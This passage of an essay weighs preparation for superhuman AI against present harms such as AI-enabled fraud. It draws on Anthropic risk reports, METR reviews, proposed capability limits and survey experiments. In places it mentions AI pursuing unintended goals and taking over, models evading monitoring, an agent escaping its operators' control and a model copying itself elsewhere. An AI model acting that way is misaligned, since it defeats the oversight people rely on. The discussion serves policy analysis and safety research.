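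A response that takes three years has to begin before a sudden takeoff does, so planners would need an earlier warning sign, such as the share of AI research that AI does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures for this share and concludes that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from one company's data is a rough method, but if Todd is right, a three-year response that began in November 2026 would be ready almost two years after Anthropic's research was nearly automated.

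### Which mistake costs more?

Planners rarely know how much warning they will get, so they have to compare two possible mistakes. They may start early and find that they could have waited, which wastes money and effort. Or they may wait too long and suffer a loss that an earlier start would have prevented. If C is the cost of the first mistake and L the cost of the second, starting early is the better bet when the probability that waiting would be too late is above

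C ÷ (C + L)

If starting too late would be 99 times as bad as starting needlessly, the threshold for starting is a 1% chance that early work is needed. Irreversible harms such as extinction tend to produce low thresholds like this, because no later effort can make up for a late start. A needless start is easier to recover from, since a foundation that funds unnecessary research can spend its next grant on something else.

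Acting early can also be the harder mistake to undo. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct it and compensate the customers. But a legislature might respond to the mere possibility of such errors with a ban that later governments are unlikely to repeal. If an unnecessary ban would do nine times as much harm as waiting too long, acting early makes sense only if the chance that waiting would be too late is above 90%.

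C should include the loss of credibility that worries Hanson. How much credibility people lose depends partly on what they say. He thinks an engineer who warns that a type of pipe could break keeps more credibility than one who says it will break soon, since most pipes don't. Similarly, advocates of early work on AI can say what might happen and what they would do about it without predicting a date.

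### What can be left to later AI?

A newer argument for waiting does not depend on human-level AI being far off. If AI becomes vastly more capable than people and pursues the goals they intend, it can solve most of their other problems. If it pursues other goals and takes over, work on those problems will have been wasted. On this argument, people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later.

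MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that some problems can wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, extra money for finding drugs by hand mainly helps patients in the few years before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, both of which will probably come late in a period of very fast progress.

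Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI may damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help with governance. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then own the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to do something about it comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this can happen:

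- Early rules can last. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. The last major international agreement on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change.
- Some things take years however clever the advisers are. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to judge the advice they receive, and voters may have to wait for the next election to replace a leader.
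- Rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make the deal.

The early agreement in the last example would help only if both sides could make it binding, because a winner strong enough to take everything may also be strong enough to break its promise. The argument about slow institutions is stronger, because elections and training already take years.

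People can also change when AI help arrives and who receives it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests collecting specialised data so that AI becomes useful for a particular problem sooner, and removing procurement rules that would keep officials from using it. Developers could decide in advance whether an AI adviser should help a politician pursue purely selfish aims. Countries could also postpone a problem, for instance by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have used AI to think about how to govern what comes next.

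All of this assumes that the later AI is trustworthy. Research into whether it can be trusted is the hardest work to leave to that AI, because people would need an independent way to check its answer.

### Could people read the signs in 2026?

Anthropic's risk reports show that warning signs are hard to recognise, even for people looking for them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

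Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought readers could learn little from it about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

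METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, and METR asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give earlier notice.

The next report, in August, came closer to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested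 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is long enough for a three-month takeoff to begin and end.

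On the same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration was much clearer in results from Anthropic's unreleased models.

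In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. A warning based on expectations can give people more time to respond, but outsiders can check the forecast only if they see the data behind it.

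Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot see inside AI laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. The company also plans to give resident outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams.

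So far, outsiders have depended on Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. More access would not remove all doubt. METR's November assessment says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it.

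### Deciding in advance

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a measure passes a set threshold. For example, a company might promise that if AI doubles the speed of its research, it will stop training larger models until outside evaluators approve its safeguards. The promise requires little of the company while the measure stays low. It also lets the company respond faster once the threshold is passed, because people have already argued about what to do. People who doubt that takeoff will be sudden can support the promise too, since they expect the company to reach the threshold later or never.

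The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a measure doubles every year, the danger begins when it reaches 16, and the response takes three years. The trigger should then be no higher than 2, which is three doublings before 16. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same trigger leaves only 18 months to respond. Planners who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore need to set triggers lower than the past trend suggests.

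In November 2026, OpenAI proposed commitments of this kind for the whole industry. Companies would promise not to pass a common limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the commitments partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

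On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* expanded this into a plan for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that companies should share the same rules so that cautious ones would not fall behind, and said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

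As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. In a short commentary on the plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the principle, but it fairly describes what anyone has promised so far. Unless the limit is a specific number and someone checks it, a company that wants to continue can always say it hasn't reached the limit.

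The choice of measure is also in dispute. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and agrees that perplexity is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

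Those gains can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists some of Kaplan's examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training score but rated 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but rated 137 on the index to o3's 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

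Companies can also easily game the score by rearranging their training or the format of the test, so a model could stay under the limit without being any less capable. A limit might even make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict. Each company also calculates the score with its own code, so people can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

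Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, which would make it harder to game any single number. But on the last measure, Anthropic reported "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, while METR calculated 1.97. Anyone making a promise that takes effect at exactly two would have to decide beforehand who does the calculation and how to treat a result that close.

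## How should this risk be weighed against nearer, more tangible ones?

Money and attention that go to preparing for superhuman AI could go to problems that already hurt people. The risk should be weighed against the harm that AI already does through fraud, discrimination, military errors and lost jobs. It should also be weighed against other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which have more historical precedent than an AI takeover.

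### Present harms and other catastrophes

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count losses from scams that use AI. Victims filed 22,364 complaints and lost $893 million, or about $40,000 each, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The scammers used AI to clone voices and make fake profiles and identity documents. Reported losses from all internet crime came to almost $21 billion, so AI scams accounted for about 4%. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the AI figure a minimum. Many victims never report a fraud, and some cannot tell that the voice on the phone was fake.

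COVID-19 shows how large the second kind of harm can be. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that it killed more than 7 million people worldwide. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its economic output while people stayed home to avoid a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population.

No full-scale nuclear war has happened, so estimates of its likelihood rely on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and judgement. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the chance of one in the next century at about 3%, while Ord puts it at about 5%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070.

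These numbers are also partly guesswork, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they differ in kind from estimates of an AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative in this sense. Nuclear war is not, because more research will not reveal that it was impossible all along.

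The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify ignoring speculative risks. Astronomers responded to the 2% by taking more measurements. Similarly, if research could show whether AI systems are likely to act against their operators, that is a reason to fund it.

The comparison between catastrophes also depends on what we count. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, which makes AI look a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. But a nuclear war that killed billions of people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered. The next table instead shows deaths among people alive today. It follows Shulman and Thornley in assuming that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, and it treats each of the other two catastrophes as killing all 8 billion.

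| Catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 5 billion | 250 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 8 billion | 240 million |
| AI | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million |

In the running illustration, a persuasive argument against a sudden takeoff lowers the total risk from AI from 9.5% to about 6%, or from 760 million expected deaths to about 480 million. That is still about twice the figure for either nuclear war or pandemics, but a donor could reasonably prefer those fields if they had better projects or needed money more.

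The ranking is rough. The pandemic figure leaves out engineered pandemics that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. Ord's 10% for AI combined a 20% risk from human-level AI with a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2120, and that 50% now looks too low.

### What one more unit of work achieves

As with work on different kinds of takeoff, the choice depends on how much good additional money would do, not just on the size of the problem. Losses of $893 million are tiny compared with a risk to 8 billion lives, but a $1 million system of bank warnings that prevented 5% of those losses would save about $45 million a year. If the banks were going to install the system anyway, a donor who paid for it would achieve nothing.

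Suppose that two programmes cost the same and that only people alive today count. Programme A reliably saves 1,000 lives. Programme B removes one ten-thousandth of a catastrophic risk to all 8 billion people. The numbers are illustrative.

| Total risk | B's true effect | Expected lives B saves | Better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | As estimated | 76,000 | Yes |
| 6% | As estimated | 48,000 | Yes |
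| 6% | One tenth of the estimate | 4,800 | Yes |
| 9.5% | One hundredth of the estimate | 760 | No |
| 6% | One hundredth of the estimate | 480 | No |

The argument about takeoff lowers B's value by about a third, but nobody knows the effect of such a programme to within a third. At a total risk of 9.5%, A becomes the better choice if the estimate of B's effect is more than 76 times too high, and at 6% the threshold is 48 times. The takeoff argument therefore changes the choice only if the estimate is between 48 and 76 times too high.

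An error that large is quite possible. If 1,000 researchers could remove a tenth of the risk in ten years, B's effect would equal what ten of them achieve in a year. If all 1,000 would remove only a thousandth of the risk in that time, the estimate of B's effect is a hundred times too high. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe prevented, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth.

Doubt about the size of the effect does not necessarily favour A. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the original estimate is right and a 98% chance that it is a hundred times too high. At a total risk of 6%, B still saves about 1,400 lives in expectation.

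Doubt about the direction of the effect is more damaging. Safety work can backfire, for example by helping a company build more powerful systems sooner. If B had a 51% chance of lowering the risk by the estimated amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, it would save only about 960 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than A. Donors therefore have reason to check that B is likely to help before they argue about whether it removes a ten-thousandth or a millionth of the risk.

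Jones applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction from AI is 1% over ten years, and society could eliminate half of that risk if it spent enough. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on reducing the risk every year, even if society gives no weight to future generations. If the risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3%.

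Those results depend on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. In the simplified version of the model, if spending that much would remove less than about a sixth of that risk, the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones tries a wide range of values, but they are all assumptions.

### The case for tangible risks

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, concentrates on present and near-future harms. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how people compare them with present ones.

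One objection is that counting future generations lets even a 1% chance of preventing extinction outweigh anything that could be done for people today. Shulman and Thornley partly agree. They argue that a government reasoning this way would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. But they show that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on counting future generations, and neither does the comparison between A and B.

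Loi and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they doubt that personal judgements about unprecedented events should be treated as probabilities. They add that comparing risks by arithmetic favours whatever is easy to count. Someone who is refused a job because software discriminates against them has been wronged, and saving lives elsewhere doesn't cancel that wrong, but a calculation of expected lives leaves it out.

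Loi and colleagues also suspect that these calculations overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make governments less able to cooperate and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to establish how often such dangers are overlooked.

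Some also complain that people treat the arrival of superhuman AI as settled, when societies could choose what kinds of AI to build. The running illustration does assume that it arrives. If the chance of that were 50%, the 6% total would fall to 3% and Programme B would save about 24,000 lives. B would still beat A, though by less, and deciding not to build such AI would become another option to compare.

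Loi and colleagues also argue that worrying about extinction suits AI companies, because it lets them appear responsible without threatening their profits. This argument was more convincing before OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which the company said had hurt its competitive position. A company can still use safety research to draw attention away from its other conduct. That is a reason to examine its conduct, but it is weak evidence about how large the risk is.

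A practical advantage of working on present harms is that people can find out whether they are succeeding. AlgorithmWatch studied how AI systems handled regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer can fix that fault, and anyone can repeat the test to see whether the fix worked. Success would be harder to detect in Programme B, because its only result would be the absence of a catastrophe that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

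Known victims, such as people who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam, can explain what would have stopped them from sending the money, demand compensation, and persuade other voters. Democratic support is therefore easier to win for a law against voice fraud than for one based on a disputed forecast.

### Measurability is not importance

These are good reasons to expect work on tangible risks to be better run, but they don't show that those risks matter most. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss "actual risks" instead. But a risk can be real before it has hurt anyone. A health ministry that set its 2019 budget by the previous year's deaths would have spent almost nothing preparing for a new coronavirus.

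Some AI safety projects also provide more feedback than others. Researchers cannot stage a real catastrophe to test their work, but they can plant a hidden fault in an AI system and see whether a monitoring method finds it. Someone who cares about feedback could favour projects with tests like this.

The victims of a catastrophe would be identifiable people as well. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their calculation spreads the risk evenly over the century, which could be badly wrong for any one decade. But it expresses the risk in the same terms as road safety, as a danger to each person now alive.

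*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes much further than AlgorithmWatch, arguing that what it calls speculative risks, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, mainly distract people from observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power. Part of its evidence is that AI progress was slowing. Annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, even as companies spent far more. But gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed.

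El Louadi's own ranking also shows that being observable is not enough to make a risk a priority. It lists the concentration of power as well documented but hard to reduce, so a donor who chose causes only by visibility could spend a lot on a real problem and change very little.

The dispute over extinction may also depend less on values than AlgorithmWatch's criticisms suggest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes and value judgements. On both extinction and job losses, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

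The podcast's guests tend to argue about science and technology, so the study may under-represent people who care most about rights and justice. Better evidence about AI could change the priorities of the people it does cover without changing their values.

### Does worrying about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

El Louadi's claim about distraction is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

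Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

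Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

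One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Throughout, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but thought the two would have a similar impact if they happened.

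The experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people dismiss the other. They are much weaker evidence about politics. A participant can rate one problem highly without rating the other lower, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. Reading five headlines also differs from years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure how governments or foundations spend their money.

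Narayanan used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025). Narayanan thinks the feared distraction has not happened, either in individual opinion or among the groups that lobby governments. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he says, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being reluctant to work together. This is an informed observer's impression, not a measurement, but it covers some of what the experiments leave out.

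Mowshowitz suspects that if either concern undermines the other, concern about present harms undermines concern about extinction, because some American politicians associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and stop listening when they hear it. One of his readers points out that this could be true even if, as Hoes and Gilardi conclude, concern about extinction does not reduce concern about present harms.

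In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), Scott Alexander asks why people make the distraction argument about AI but hardly ever about anything else. He observes that nobody tells campaigners against police brutality to worry about fabricated evidence instead. Concern about one kind of police misconduct tends to increase concern about the other, so economists would call the two worries complements. If they were substitutes, more concern about one would mean less concern about the other. Unrelated worries mostly have no effect on each other.

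Causes can compete for money. A funder with a fixed budget for disability, for example, might have to choose between research into cures and support for disabled people. But Alexander argued that long-term AI safety was funded by people who wanted to prevent existential catastrophes. If they gave up on AI, he argued, they would probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war rather than biased algorithms.

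If Alexander is right, AI safety competes directly with work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war for money from foundations concerned with catastrophes. A lower estimate of AI risk could therefore shift money to those causes, but that shift may have no effect on the budget for fighting AI fraud.

His argument is weaker for governments. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a research fund whose backers include British and Canadian government institutes. A public institute that works on several AI risks has limited staff and money, so the time its specialists spend on loss of control leaves less for fraud. Concern about extinction could still help efforts to reduce present harms overall if it persuaded the government to create the institute.

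Campaigners may also win more support by talking about nearer problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for an approach based on jobs, relationships and mental health. Public attention to extinction surged in September 2026, so their view of those warnings may need revising. Their findings also concern what moves people, which is a poor guide to how large each risk is.

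### Does fast AI progress make other work pointless?

The risk of catastrophe alone does not support the stronger claim, made by some people, that there is little point in working on anything else if superhuman AI is only a few years away. A 6% chance that everyone dies reduces the value of Programme A by at most 6%.

The possibility that AI will soon solve other problems matters more, but mainly for slow projects. Suppose a health programme would save 50 lives a year for 20 years, and there is a 50% chance that AI makes it unnecessary after five. The number of lives it can be expected to save then falls from 1,000 to 625. A programme that saves 1,000 people next year is unaffected. Someone who expects fast progress therefore has a reason to choose quicker projects, but needs a separate argument to choose AI safety over all of them.

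Fast progress can also make other work more urgent. If AI helps more people design dangerous pathogens, the world will need better vaccines and protective equipment sooner.

### Measures that serve both

Some measures reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. If companies have to report serious incidents, the same office can learn about both a chatbot that helps scammers and an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. Outside evaluators with access to a model can test it for discrimination as well as deception. Good security keeps criminals from stealing a model, and may also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

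Whether such measures work depends on their details. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that this duty has important limits and that incidents could go unreported if regulators interpret it too narrowly. It illustrates this risk with two incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

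Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, works better against some risks than others. It suits fraud or discrimination, where a victim can sue. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only indirectly, by making companies fix faults while the damage is still small.

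A shared measure also has to do better than splitting the budget equally between A and B. If the total risk is 6%, an equal split would save about 24,500 lives if the estimate of B's effect is right, and about 740 if that estimate is a hundred times too high. A shared measure that is half as effective as A against present harms and half as effective as B against catastrophe would save the same number. To be worth choosing, it has to be more than half as effective as A and B at their respective tasks. This is plausible for incident reporting because one system can collect both kinds of report.

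Narayanan and Kapoor base their own policy on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They put forward four groups of measures:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the knowledge and skills that governments need, through research, transparency rules and technical staff
- direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
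- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with very different views of AI to accept the first three groups of policies. Policies in the fourth group reduce one set of risks but may increase the other. Releasing models openly would help defenders and keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a handful of companies has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between these policies would work. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously while preparing to change course.

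A persuasive argument against a sudden takeoff strengthens the case for resilience, because most resilience measures work only if people have time to notice a problem and respond. Resilience would be a poor defence against a system that became vastly superhuman within weeks. It also protects against some gradual risks better than others. Securing a hospital's computers would not help citizens whose government no longer needed them, though the first group of measures might.

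Kapoor and Narayanan give more concrete examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, software companies responded with better updates, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids, which often cannot afford it. They also want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully. That would make an engineered pandemic less likely whether or not the attacker used AI, so it is also relevant when comparing catastrophes.

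Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting who can obtain powerful AI delays wider access by only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. They accept that short restrictions may help if defenders use the time to repair their systems. But they object to relying on restrictions alone, because that defence fails everywhere at once if someone finds a cheaper way to train a model.

Governments have nevertheless been slow to invest in resilience. Building resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action by the US federal government even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the debate support. A donor who is unsure how to weigh catastrophe against present harms may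 do more good with the next dollar by helping to get these measures adopted than by funding either side's favourite project.
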